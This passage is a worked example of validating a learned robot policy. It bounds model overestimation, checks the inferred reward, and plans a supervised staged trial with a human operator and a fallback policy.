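In the model, the policy makes a discounted total of eight common moves and two fast turns. The model could therefore overestimate the return by as much as 9 × (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.05) = 1.62, so the real return could be as low as 5.9. This possible error is larger than the predicted gain of 1.5, which would have looked convincing without the held-out test and the count of fast turns.

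The other checks are inconclusive. A second model scores the policy at 7.4, but it was trained on equally few fast turns. The learned reward ranks 90 of 100 pairs of trips the same way people do, and a policy trained on a reward of zero behaves quite differently, so the reward seems to be sensible and to affect the policy's behavior. Off-policy evaluation gives 7.1, with an interval from 5.5 to 8.7. The team therefore has an operator supervise 600 more fast turns.

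| Jams in the new turns | Predicted return | Possible overestimate | Smallest likely gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Staged trial |
| 30 | 6.9 after retraining | 0.9 | 0 | Stop |

With 30 jams, the team corrects the model, infers the reward again and retrains the policy, which now avoids fast turns. For simplicity, this example assumes that the current policy still scores 6.0. Four times as much data on common moves would roughly halve the remaining error, but the smallest likely gain would still be only 0.45, so the team keeps the current policy.

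With no jams, the team runs 300 supervised trips, keeping the current policy ready to take over. If returns have a standard deviation of 3 across trips, the average will be accurate to within about 0.34, enough to tell a return of 7.5 from the required 6.5. People also rate the trips, in case the learned reward has missed something they dislike. The trial is much less informative about rare accidents. Even 300 trips without an injury are compatible with an injury rate of one in 100, so the team should keep the operator in place as it expands the trial.
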